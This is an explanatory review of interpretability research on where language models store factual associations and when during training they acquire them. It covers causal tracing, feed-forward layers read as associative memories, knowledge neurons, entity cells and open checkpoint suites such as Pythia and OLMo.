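# Where Language Models Store Facts and When They Learn Them

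## What does it mean to say where a fact is stored and when it was learned?

A large language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability for every possible next piece of text. Its predictions depend on its weights (also called parameters), which are numbers that stay fixed while the model is in use. Small research models have tens of millions of weights, and larger ones have many billions. Training adjusts the weights until the model predicts text well, and nobody enters facts into them by hand. A model trained on enough text will complete "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". The prompt does not name the city, so the link between the tower and the city must come from the weights, and training must have put it there at some point.

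Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks, have investigated where models store facts and when they learn them, mostly in separate projects. "Where" and "when" each refer to several different measurements.

Most of this work represents a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Space Needle, located in, Seattle). Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write it as $(s, r, o)$ and test whether a model can supply $o$ when given a prompt that states $s$ and $r$. The prompt must have only one right answer. Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Time Course MechInterp*, avoided "The Eiffel Tower is located in", because both Paris and France complete it, and excluded subjects that give the answer away, such as the Leaning Tower of Pisa. Triples leave out much of what people ordinarily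 call knowledge, such as how to do long division or why a treaty failed, and findings about triples may not apply to it.

### From prompt to answer

The model first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model from 2021 that many of these studies use, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. It splits "Needle" into "Need" and "le", as shown in an example from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023). The subject therefore takes four tokens, and if "is", "in" and "downtown" take one each, the prompt has seven positions.

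Each token then becomes a vector, a list of numbers that the model looks up in a table called the embedding matrix. From here on every position carries its own running vector, the residual stream, and the model passes these vectors through a stack of layers: 28 in GPT-J, 48 in the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2. Each layer adds two things to the vector at each position. In the notation of Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*,

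$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

where $x_i^{\ell}$ is the vector at position $i$ after layer $\ell$, $a_i^{\ell}$ comes from the layer's attention heads and $m_i^{\ell}$ from its feed-forward layer. All of these vectors are activations. They exist for one prompt only, and the model computes new ones for the next.

An attention head copies information between positions. For position $i$ it scores every position up to and including $i$, takes an average of (transformed) vectors weighted by those scores, and adds the result to the stream at $i$. Nothing else in the network moves information from one token to another, and the movement goes one way, from earlier tokens to later ones. The feed-forward layer, which papers also call the MLP or FFN, works on each position by itself. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function $\sigma$, and multiplies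 by a second matrix:

$$m_i^{\ell} = W_F^{\ell}\,\sigma\big(W_I^{\ell}(a_i^{\ell} + x_i^{\ell-1})\big)$$

GPT-J runs the two parts side by side, so its feed-forward layer receives only $x_i^{\ell-1}$. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into one score per vocabulary item, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one. For the close variant "The Space Needle is in the city of", Hase's group report that GPT-J gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. When they added random noise to the embeddings of the four subject tokens, that probability fell to 0.001.

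Because attention is one-way, the model's computation at "le", the last token of "The Space Needle", can't depend on the words "is in downtown" that follow. Whatever the layers add at "le" therefore has to serve any question that might come next, whether about the tower's height, its architect or its city. The model produces its answer at "downtown", so information has to move there from "le". In GPT-2 and GPT-J, Geva and colleagues found that early feed-forward layers add many attributes of the subject at its last token, and that attention heads in the upper layers then usually extract the attribute that fits the relation in the prompt.

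### Three things "where" can mean

A claim about *storage location* concerns the weights that hold the information a fact depends on. It would be true or false even if nobody ever ran the model. Setting some weights to zero and checking whether the model loses the fact can show that those weights are necessary, but not that they store the fact. An attention head that carries information from the subject to the end of the prompt, for example, might be needed for thousands of facts and hold none of them. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) therefore search for components whose removal damages one fact in one form of question while leaving other facts, and other questions about the same fact, nearly intact.

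The *recall site* is the layer and token position at which the fact appears in the activations during an answer. Meng and colleagues looked for it with causal tracing, which corrupts the subject and then restores single activations to see which of them bring "Seattle" back. The middle layers at the last subject token stood out. Identifying the weights that store the fact takes a further inference, because the vector at "le" after layer 15 is the sum of the token's embedding and everything that fifteen layers have added, including information that attention brought in from "Space" and "Need". The fact can therefore appear in the activations well after the layer whose weights supplied it. Meng and colleagues hypothesized that the middle feed-forward layers store facts, and tested this separately by changing weights.

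The third meaning is the *editable weights*, which someone can change to alter the answer. Meng's group used a method called ROME to change one matrix in one layer so that the model placed the Space Needle in Paris. A successful edit shows that changing the chosen weights can change the answer. It is weaker evidence about where the old answer came from, since a change in one layer can override what another layer supplies. Hase and colleagues applied ROME to nine layers of GPT-J. At each of these layers except the last, the edits achieved on average more than 96% of the largest possible gain in the new answer's probability. If a fact were stored wherever it could be edited, nearly every layer they tried would count as the place where it is stored.

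In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that a transformer can represent and process the same information redundantly in many components, and that a component with a strong causal effect may be only a small part of the mechanism. Some facts may therefore have no compact location in the model.

### How training changes the weights

Training starts with random weights. The training program takes a batch of text, has the model predict each token from the ones before it, and computes the loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. It then computes the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss would change as each weight changes. An update shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and the program repeats the process with the next batch. If a batch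 contains a sentence saying that the Space Needle is in downtown Seattle, the update will tend to make "Seattle" more probable in that context by changing many weights, each by a tiny amount.

The sentence shares its update with a lot of other text. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, trained their models on batches of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens each, or about 2.1 million tokens per update, for 143,000 updates. Common optimizers, the procedures that turn gradients into updates, also keep a running average of past gradients, known as momentum, so a batch continues to move the weights after its own step. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, calculate that with their settings a sequence's share in this average takes 50 steps to shrink to about half a percent. Many training runs also use weight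 decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step, regardless of the text.

Pretraining is the long first stage, on general text. Fine-tuning is later, shorter training on chosen data, for instance to make the model follow instructions, and it updates the model in the same way. Current models go through several stages. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that had up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, then 100 billion tokens of "midtraining" on material selected for mathematics, code and question answering, then an extension to long documents, and then fine-tuning. A model could learn a fact at any of these stages, or at several.

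A checkpoint is a saved copy of all the weights at one step. Saving a checkpoint at every step is impractical for large models. For a model with 6.9 billion weights and 143,000 updates, it would mean storing about $10^{15}$ numbers. Developers keep only some checkpoints, and many publish only the last one.

### Four things "when" can mean

The first candidate for the date a fact was learned is *exposure*, the step at which the batch contained text stating the fact. Chang and colleagues write $T_k$ for the set of all steps whose batch contained a given passage $k$. In principle, anyone with the training records can look up these steps without running the model. This is difficult for a famous landmark, because someone has to decide whether to count a paraphrase, or a travel diary that mentions the tower and the city three sentences apart. Chang and colleagues avoided this problem by writing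 passages about invented subjects, such as a government of Mars, and inserting them into the training data at steps they chose.

They could then measure the second candidate, the step at which the fact's *probability first rose*. They resumed training the OLMo model from saved checkpoints and tracked the log probability of the right phrase at every step. It jumped soon after each insertion, peaked within a short window, and fell again as training continued on other text. Such a rise may not change what the model writes. If the probability of "Seattle" goes from one in a million to one in ten thousand, its log probability has risen a lot, but the model still answers with something else.

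A third date is when the model *could reliably answer*. Elhelo and colleagues define an emergence step $E(f,t)$ for fact $f$ and task $t$, where a task is a form of question, such as multiple choice or fill-in-the-blank. It is the first checkpoint at which the probability of the correct answer's first token, adjusted for guessing and averaged over different wordings of the question, exceeds 0.6. The threshold is a convention, and they repeated the analysis at 0.4 and 0.8. The task matters more than the threshold, because the same fact can have different dates for different forms of question. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) describes an extreme case. Two models went through identical training on the target facts, and both could reproduce them as plain statements. When the request took the form of a list, the model whose earlier training had used only statements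 scored 0.000, while the one whose earlier training had used five forms of request scored 0.977. A model can evidently store a fact and still fail completely at extraction, which is producing the stored fact in answer to a question.

The last sense is *recency*, how long ago the model was last trained on the fact. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, fine-tuned a small Llama model on six sets of questions about people under made-up names, one set after another. Afterwards, the average activations for the six sets lay along a line in the order of training, and a simple classifier reading the activations distinguished names in the first set from names in the sixth with more than 90% accuracy. Training again on an earlier set moved it to the recent end of the line, so a set's position did not reflect when the model first saw it. The activations did not depend only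 on last exposure either. After 30 further passes through all six sets shuffled together, which made every set equally recent, the classifier's accuracy was still about 63%, compared with 50% for guessing.

These dates can be far apart for a single fact. In a hypothetical example, a model is first trained on the Space Needle's location at step 1,200, gives the correct answer a slightly higher probability a few steps later, first answers reliably at the step 30,000 checkpoint, and is last trained on the fact at step 142,000. Saying that the model learned the fact at step 30,000 would be correct in one of the four senses.

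### Models with a public history

Studying when a model learns a fact requires checkpoints saved during training, and studying the effect of exposure to that fact also requires the training data in its original order. Few developers release either. Qwen 3 32B, a strong model with downloadable weights, was released without even its base model, the version before fine-tuning. The evidence on timing therefore comes mainly from two model families built for research.

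Pythia consists of 16 models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. There are two models of each size, one trained on the Pile, a public collection of English text, and the other on a copy with near-duplicates removed. All the models trained on the same version received the same data in the same order. Biderman and colleagues released 154 checkpoints per model: the untrained state, ten from the first 512 steps, and one for every thousand steps after that. They also released a tool that reconstructs each training batch. By their count, BLOOM, one of the more open earlier suites, had eight checkpoints.

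The record of Pythia's training still has gaps. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) left out the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model because its checkpoints might not match its documented data order. The Pythia release also did not include the optimizer's internal state, such as momentum, so nobody can recompute the actual training updates exactly from the checkpoints alone.

The second family comes from the Allen Institute for AI. *OLMo* (2024) released models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, along with their data, code, training logs and hundreds of checkpoints. Optimizer states and batch contents are public too, so Chang's group could resume the original training with their Martian passages added. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) extended the family to 32 billion parameters and thousands of checkpoints, and Olmo 3 added the data and checkpoints for every later stage of training.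 Marin, Apertus and LLM360's K2-V2 are also fully open.

A study can date what a model learns only as precisely as the spacing of its checkpoints allows. Hakimi and colleagues examined 40 checkpoints from OLMo-7B at intervals of 5,000 steps, or about 20 billion tokens. Their data would not show a fact that the model learned and lost again within one interval.

### One process, two bodies of work

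Write $\theta_0$ for the initial weights and $\Delta_s$ for the update at step $s$. The finished model is then

$$\theta_T = \theta_0 + \sum_{s=0}^{T-1} \Delta_s$$

and the same holds for each weight taken singly. Any set of weights that holds the Space Needle's location has a history made up of dated changes. Conversely, whenever the model came to give the answer, particular weights had moved by particular amounts. Place and time describe one process.

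Most studies nonetheless measure either where a fact is stored or when it was learned. A table in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) contrasts mechanistic work, which studies the final weights and activations, with developmental work, which studies checkpoints over time. Barez and colleagues likewise observe that most interpretability research treats the trained model as static. Some recent work combines the two approaches. Hakimi's group tracked the components involved in recalling facts across checkpoints, although this shows which parts were active at each stage and not which updates had changed them. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) comes closer, with a method that divides the effect of an update among training sequences and groups of weights.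 However, the method was applied to passages that Pythia models can recite word for word, rather than to facts that the models can give in many wordings, and the updates had to be simulated at saved checkpoints.

The equation is not enough to determine when the model learned a fact, for two reasons. First, the records are incomplete. Two neighbouring Pythia checkpoints differ by the sum of a thousand updates, drawn from 2.1 billion tokens, in which changes due to text about the Space Needle are mixed with changes due to everything else and may partly cancel. Second, even with a record of every update, we could not simply add up their effects on the answer as we add up the updates themselves, because the effect of changing one weight depends on the values of all the others. An update at step 5,000 may have made "Seattle" more probable at the time. That change is still part of the sum at step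 143,000, but the weights have been updated many thousands of times since, so it may now raise the probability of "Seattle" by more, by less, or not at all.

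## How can weights hold a fact?

About two-thirds of the weights in a standard transformer layer are in its feed-forward part. If the running vectors have length $d$ and the hidden width is the usual $4d$, the two feed-forward matrices contain $8d^2$ weights, compared with $4d^2$ for attention. The first detailed proposal for how weights could hold a fact was about these two matrices.

### Feed-forward layers as key-value memories

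For an input $x$, a feed-forward layer computes $W_F\,\sigma(W_I x)$. Write $k_i$ for the $i$-th row of $W_I$ and $v_i$ for the $i$-th column of $W_F$. The same computation is then a sum:

$$m = \sum_{i} \sigma(k_i \cdot x)\, v_i$$

Each term belongs to one neuron. The dot product $k_i \cdot x$ is large when the input matches $k_i$, and $\sigma$ turns poor matches into values at or near zero. The neuron adds $v_i$, scaled by the result, to the residual stream. At the end, the model scores every word by the dot product of the stream with that word's output vector, so adding $v_i$ favours words whose output vectors point in a similar direction. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) called the $k_i$ keys and the $v_i$ values in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. They interpret each neuron as a small rule that makes certain words more likely when the text matches a certain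 pattern.

They checked the rule's two halves separately, in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text with 4,096 neurons per layer. For the keys, they sampled ten neurons per layer and found the 25 training passages that activated each one most. Graduate students looked for patterns that recurred in at least three of the 25, and found at least one for every neuron and 3.6 on average. One first-layer neuron responded to text ending in "substitutes", and one in the last layer to text about television shows. For the values, they checked whether the word that $v_i$ boosts most was the one that came next in the neuron's top passage. It almost never was in layers 1 to 10. In higher layers the agreement rose to about 3.5%, which is low but far above the 0.0004% expected by chance.

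A layer's prediction usually depended on many neurons. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top-ranked word differed from that of every individual neuron. The study examined patterns in text, such as phrases and topics, rather than facts, and it did not change any key or value to see whether the model's output changed as well. Later work on facts still adopted its account of the feed-forward layer.

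### Two facts in one matrix

A matrix can store associations without giving each one its own neuron. The linear associative memory, which *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (2026) traces back to neural models of 1972, does it with a sum:

$$W = \sum_i v_i k_i^\top$$

Here a "key" is a vector that goes into the matrix, and no longer a row of weights. The product $v_i k_i^\top$ is a table whose entry in row $a$ and column $b$ is the $a$-th number of $v_i$ times the $b$-th number of $k_i$. Multiplying $W$ by one of the stored keys gives

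$$W k_j = (k_j \cdot k_j)\, v_j + \sum_{i \neq j} (k_i \cdot k_j)\, v_i$$

The first term is the value we want. The rest is interference from the other facts, and it vanishes if the keys are orthogonal, meaning that their dot products are zero.

Take two facts and vectors of length two. Let the Space Needle have the key $k_1 = (0.6, 0.8)$ and Seattle the value $v_1 = (1, 1)$; let the Colosseum have the key $k_2 = (0.8, -0.6)$ and Rome the value $v_2 = (1, -1)$. The keys are orthogonal, since $0.48 - 0.48 = 0$. The memory is

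$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.8 \\ 0.6 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & -0.6 \\ -0.8 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.4 & 0.2 \\ -0.2 & 1.4 \end{pmatrix}$$

and it returns both facts exactly: $Wk_1 = (1, 1)$ and $Wk_2 = (1, -1)$.

If the Colosseum's key is changed to $(1, 0)$, it overlaps with the Space Needle's key, and their dot product is 0.6. The matrix becomes $\begin{pmatrix} 1.6 & 0.8 \\ -0.4 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}$, and the Space Needle's key now retrieves $(1.6, 0.4)$, which is Seattle plus 0.6 times Rome. Seattle is still the answer, because a language model only has to rank the candidates, and Seattle scores $(1,1)\cdot(1.6, 0.4) = 2.0$ while Rome scores 1.2. But if the memory also held a second Roman landmark whose key overlapped just as much, Rome would score 2.4 to Seattle's 2.0, and the answer for the Space Needle would become Rome.

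Where in the first matrix is the fact about Seattle? All four weights are sums of a contribution from each fact. The 0.2 in the top right corner is 0.8 from Seattle and −0.6 from Rome. Setting that weight to zero turns the two answers into $(0.84, 1)$ and $(1.12, -1)$, so both change a little and neither is lost. To remove Seattle and leave Rome untouched, we would have to subtract the whole table $v_1k_1^\top$, which alters every weight. If we treat the four weights as coordinates, the fact is a direction in a four-dimensional space. (ROME, the editing method from the previous section, makes a change of this shape to a real feed-forward matrix.)

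The neuron-by-neuron picture is a special case in which every key has a single non-zero entry, so each fact has its own column of $W$ and one neuron switches it on. The mathematics doesn't require keys to have this form, and whether trained models come close to it is an empirical question.

### How many facts fit

A $d \times d$ matrix has room for only $d$ orthogonal keys, so it can hold only $d$ facts without interference. Tolerating some interference raises the limit well above $d$. Two random unit vectors in $d$ dimensions typically have a dot product of magnitude about $1/\sqrt{d}$. Suppose a matrix holds $N$ facts with random keys and values. The right answer scores about 1. Each stored fact changes a wrong answer's score by a key overlap times a value overlap, or about $1/d$. The signs are random, so $N$ such contributions add up to roughly $\sqrt{N}/d$, which stays below 1 until $N$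 approaches $d^2$. For $d = 1{,}024$, that would be about a million facts.

Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, proved a version of this in which logarithmic factors lower the limit somewhat. Their proof assumes that no two keys share a value. If keys do share values, as the two Roman landmarks do, interference in favour of the same wrong answer adds up, and capacity can fall back to about $d$. They also obtained a limit near $md$ for a feed-forward layer with $m$ neurons. Both kinds of memory can therefore hold a number of facts roughly proportional to their number of weights.

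The same paper proves that attention can store facts too. An attention head multiplies the vectors it copies by a value matrix and an output matrix, which can serve as an associative memory. In the construction, the subject's token retrieves the sum of everything stored about that subject (for the Space Needle, Seattle together with its height and its architect). The relation's token retrieves the sum of all possible answers to that relation, such as Seattle, Rome and every other city. When the two sums are added, Seattle counts twice because it is the only item in both, so the model outputs it. This relies on the proof's assumption that different relations have different sets of answers.

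A one-layer transformer can store all its facts in attention, or it can use attention only to bring the subject and relation together and store the facts in the feed-forward layer. When Nichani and colleagues trained small models on random facts, the number of facts stored grew in proportion to the total number of weights across many model shapes, and attention and feed-forward weights could largely substitute for each other. The models still needed a minimum amount of attention to pick out the subject and relation from the surrounding text.

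All this assumed that each token's embedding is random and stays fixed. Real models train their embeddings, and Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) showed in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* that trained embeddings are a third place where facts can be stored. Suppose there are $N$ subjects and $R$ relations. In their construction, each subject's embedding has a block for every relation, and the block encodes the answer. The feed-forward layer only has to select the block for the relation being asked about. An embedding length of $6R\log N + 1$ is enough, so the network on top of the embeddings can be tiny. The total number of weights doesn't shrink much, because the facts are now stored in the embedding table, which has a row for every subject.

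Models learned this kind of solution in training without having it built in. With 4,096 subjects and 16 relations, a one-layer model with trainable embeddings memorized every fact at length 128, while one with frozen random embeddings needed at least 512. The strongest evidence came from an experiment that kept the trained feed-forward layer, drew a fresh set of random facts, and calculated subject embeddings to encode them. With no further training, the model answered a substantial share of questions about the new facts, so the old layer can't have been storing them. The errors of models that were too small also fit this account, since 78% to 84% of them gave a correct attribute of the right subject for the wrong relation, as if a model asked for someone's birthplace gave their employer.

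In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) found the same logarithmic growth in one-layer models across eleven datasets of 45 to 49,920 facts. They argue that large language models may hold far more than earlier measurements suggested, such as Allen-Zhu and Li's figure of about 2 bits per weight. But in their experiments the vocabulary and the embedding table grow with the number of facts, and their main count of weights leaves out the embedding table. The result is probably better evidence of where small models put random facts than of how many facts fit into a given amount of memory.

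A real model has no row for "Space Needle" in its embedding table, only rows for the separate tokens. If its subject vectors have this structure, the layers must build it. Ravfogel and colleagues looked for it in five pretrained models by training a simple linear map from the vector at the last subject token to the output vector of the right answer. For facts about people, the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right word always comes first, was 0.44 at the embeddings and 0.69 at the best layer. The best layers were between half and four-fifths of the way up the model. These results show that the answers are present in the activations, but not which weights supplied them.

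### Do single neurons hold facts?

A network in which each fact has its own neuron is easy to design. Huang, Nichani and colleagues (2026) build one with orthogonal embeddings in *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers*, giving three neurons to every possible pair of subject and answer. One of the three responds most strongly when both the subject and a matching relation are present, and adds the answer's vector. Such a network has to be large, because a thousand subjects and a thousand answers would take three million neurons.

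Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, argued that something like this exists in BERT, a model that fills in blanks using the text on both sides. The version they used has 12 layers of 3,072 neurons. For each neuron they computed a score from its activation $\bar{w}$ on a prompt like "The capital of Ireland is ___":

$$\text{Attr}(w) = \bar{w} \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha \bar{w})}{\partial w}\, d\alpha$$

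$P$ is the probability of the right answer as a function of this one activation, with the model computing everything else as usual. The method is called integrated gradients. Apart from approximation error, the integral equals $P(\bar{w}) - P(0)$, the probability lost when this neuron alone is set to zero. They kept neurons that scored at least a fifth of the maximum, and then narrowed these to the ones shared by many differently worded prompts for the same fact. This second filter should remove neurons that react to wording.

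They adjusted the filter until it selected an average of two to five neurons per fact, so the small final average, 4.13, reflects that choice. Most of these neurons were in the top layers. Zeroing a fact's neurons lowered the probability of the right answer by 29.03% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31.17%. The 29.03% drop is relative, so a probability of 0.90 would fall to about 0.64. Some drop is expected because the score selects neurons whose removal lowers that probability.

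Two facts with different relations shared 0.09 neurons on average, against 1.23 for two facts with the same relation. In text from the web, the neurons for Ireland's capital responded strongly to sentences calling Dublin the capital, but weakly to a sentence about enjoying the "Dublin experience" in Ireland. When the group rewrote the value vectors of a fact's neurons to install a new answer, that answer became the model's top prediction in 34.4% of cases, compared with none when they did the same to random neurons.

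Dai's group looked only at the position of the blank, where the model predicts the answer. A neuron there might hold the fact, or it might make a type of word more likely after other parts of the model have retrieved the fact. In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied the same search to a purely grammatical choice, between "this" or "that" and "these" or "those" before a noun. In BERT, they found a plural neuron, which the search selected for every noun paired with "these" or "those", and a singular neuron, which it selected somewhat less consistently. Zeroing the plural neuron also made words like "both" and "several" less likely, although the search had not used them. These neurons were in the same top layers as those for facts and were about as sharply localized.

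Zeroing these neurons changed at most 5.2% of the model's choices. The plural neuron also affected "scattered", which appears more often with plural nouns than with singular ones. Niu and colleagues concluded that the feed-forward layers store "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge.

The first half of that conclusion seems right to me to extend to Dai's neurons.

Their method can't distinguish a neuron that holds a fact from one that favours a kind of word. But an associative memory could link "these" to plural nouns and the Space Needle to Seattle by the same means, so finding both links in the same layers does not count against feed-forward storage.

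*Darkness Visible* (2026) reports a more damaging replication. On twenty prompts with answers as different as "Paris", "Jupiter" and "Au", the method often selected the same neurons, with eight appearing in at least sixteen of the twenty lists. Zeroing the top twenty neurons for a prompt raised the probability of the right answer by 8.0 percentage points on average. The replication was small and covered one layer, and it used each prompt's top-scoring neurons instead of the few that paraphrases share. Even so, neurons that appear in nearly every list can't be where individual facts are stored.

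### Cells for entities

A more recent search looked for neurons that identify a subject, whatever the question about it. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, call them entity cells, after the "grandmother cell" of neuroscience, a hypothetical brain cell that responds to one person only. They used prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and recorded every feed-forward neuron at the last token of the name. After rescaling each activation by its mean and spread on 399 generic prompts, to give $z$, they ranked the neurons by

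$$S = \frac{(\text{mean of } z)^2}{\text{standard deviation of } z + \epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The score rewards steadiness even more than strength. A neuron with activations of 6.0 and 6.2 on two prompts scores about 370, and one with 8 and 12 scores 50. The group used only two prompts per entity, so a neuron could also score highly because two values happened to be close.

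For 99% of 200 well-known entities in Qwen2.5-7B, the top neuron lay in the first six of 28 layers. To test whether recall depends on these neurons, the group multiplied their activations by negative numbers. With a multiplier of −3, the score for recall of facts about Barack Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.123, while the score for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. This is harsher than switching a neuron off, because it adds the reverse of the neuron's normal output, and it may disrupt recall even if the neuron's usual contribution is modest.

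They also tried the opposite, activating one cell after replacing the name in a question with "X" and setting the vector at that position to an average over entities. For 109 questions that the model could answer when given the name, the right answer was among its top five words 63.3% of the time, compared with 1.8% when they activated another entity's cell. They chose the strength of the activation separately for each entity, which inflates the result.

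Most misspellings of "Barack Obama" led to the same top neuron. "FBI" and its full form also shared a top neuron, as did "Paris" in several scripts. This suggests that each neuron responds to an entity rather than a particular string of tokens. But the published list complicates that reading, because some different entities share a neuron: Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid, Troy and Helen of Troy, and Japan and the Empire of Japan. The names in each pair end in the same word, and the group took its measurements at that word.

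For 69 of the 200 entities, the top neuron failed the selective suppression test. Obscurity doesn't explain these failures, since the entities include China, Italy, California, George Washington and Muhammad. They may depend on several neurons at once, which a search for the single best one would miss. Other model families gave weaker results. In Llama-3.1-8B, 40 neurons passed the suppression test, and only five of those passed the activation test. In OLMo-7B, 23 of 37 passed both, but suppressing a neuron also damaged recall about the control entity.

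Even the clearest entity cell may not store the facts about its entity. Activating Obama's cell adds one fixed vector, scaled up or down, to the stream, and the model can then answer different questions about Obama. The vector may already encode the answers, or later layers may supply them. Yona and colleagues favour the second view and describe the cells as access points to circuits distributed across the model. On that view, the cell helps produce the key for the associative memory.

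Many current models replace the single large feed-forward layer at each level with many small ones, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. In *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency*, Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026) used questions that such models answered correctly in some languages and wrongly in others, and looked for experts that were active mainly when the answer was right. Switching off about 20 of roughly 6,000 experts made the model fail on over 40% of the questions. It still answered the rest correctly, and Bandarkar and colleagues take this as a sign that the models store knowledge redundantly and in widely dispersed places.

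## What does causal tracing measure?

A trained language model could store facts in its feed-forward weights, attention weights or embeddings, and we can't determine from theory alone which of these it uses. Meng and colleagues designed causal tracing to investigate this in real models.

### Three runs of the same prompt

In the clean run, the model receives a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", and the experimenter saves every activation. The corrupted run uses the same prompt, but the experimenter adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens before the first layer. The noise has a standard deviation three times that of the embeddings. The third run repeats the corrupted one, except that the experimenter replaces the running vector at one layer and position with its saved value from the clean run. Later layers then compute with the restored vector, while the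 other subject tokens remain corrupted.

Write $P[o]$ for the probability of the right answer $o$ in the clean run, $P_*[o]$ for its probability in the corrupted run, and $P_{*,h}[o]$ for its probability when the clean vector $h$ is back in place. The total effect of the noise and the indirect effect of $h$ are

$$\text{TE} = P[o] - P_*[o], \qquad \text{IE}(h) = P_{*,h}[o] - P_*[o]$$

Suppose a model completes "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome" at a probability of 0.80, and noise lowers this to 0.10 (the numbers here are invented). The total effect is the difference, 0.70. If restoring the vector at the last subject token after layer 15 raises the probability to 0.38, that vector's indirect effect is 0.28, or 40% of the total.

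The indirect effects of different layers can overlap, however, so they are not shares of the total effect. If restoring the vector after layer 14 instead gives 0.36, and restoring the one after layer 16 gives 0.37, the three indirect effects add up to 0.81, which is more than the total effect. Each layer passes most of its vector on to the next, so the three restorations largely repair the same information.

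The method also needs a model that already answers well. In *Editing Common Sense in Transformers*, Gupta, Mondal and colleagues (2023) traced two GPT-2 models as they judged whether statements such as "Soil absorbs oil" are plausible. The original models did poorly and showed no causal pattern, but they showed a clear one after fine-tuning on the task. A flat trace could therefore mean either that the weights lack a fact or that the model has stored it but can't yet use it, which makes traces of early checkpoints harder to interpret.

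### The traces of GPT-2 XL

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts that the 48-layer GPT-2 XL could state correctly, and sampled the noise ten times for each fact. The right answer had an average probability of 27.0% in the clean runs and 8.47% in the corrupted ones. They report an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points.

Restoring vectors had strong effects in two places. One was the last few layers at the end of the prompt, as expected, because the model reads its answer from there. Restoring the last vector brings back the clean answer whatever the noise has done elsewhere. The other was the middle layers at the last subject token, which was a new finding. Restoring one vector there, at layer 15 (counting from zero), had an average indirect effect of 8.7 percentage points, nearly half of the total effect. When the group picked the most effective vector at that token separately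 for each prompt, the probability rose to 19.5%, about 11 points above the corrupted run, so the best layer evidently varies from prompt to prompt.

They then restored only what the feed-forward layers or only what attention had added to the stream. Restoring one layer's contribution had almost no effect, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the last subject token, the feed-forward effect peaked at 6.6 points, for the ten layers around layer 17, while the attention effect reached only 1.6. At the end of the prompt, attention mattered more, and its effect peaked around layer 32.

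In a further test, the group again restored a clean vector at the subject, but froze the feed-forward outputs at that position at their values from the corrupted run, so that the restored vector could not change them. Vectors in the lowest layers then lost their effect, while vectors in higher layers kept most of theirs. Freezing attention in the same way did not have this result. This suggests that restoring an early vector helps only because later feed-forward layers process it, and that this processing is already done by the higher layers.

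Based on these results, they proposed that feed-forward layers in the middle of the model take in a vector that identifies the subject and output memorized properties of that subject. These properties accumulate over several layers, and attention later copies them to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle layers could store a given fact equally well.

### How the answer reaches the end of the prompt

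Causal tracing tests whether restoring information is enough to recover an answer. Geva and colleagues instead blocked parts of an undamaged run in GPT-2 and GPT-J to see which ones are necessary for the answer. In their account of recall, feed-forward layers first add attributes to the subject's vector, then information about the relation reaches the last token, and finally attention extracts the matching attribute from the subject.

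The evidence for the order of events comes from blocking attention. Setting a head's score for a position to $-\infty$ gives that position zero weight, so the last token receives nothing directly from it. The group blocked nine consecutive layers at a time in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J. Blocking the last token's attention to the subject lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%, with the largest drop in the middle and upper layers. Blocking its attention to the other words, which express the relation, lowered the probability by 35% to 45%, with the largest drop in earlier layers. Information about the relation still reached the last token first in prompts that put the subject and relation in a different order. Blocking does not remove information that already reached the last token in layers below the blocked ones, so these figures may understate how much the answer depends on each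 source.

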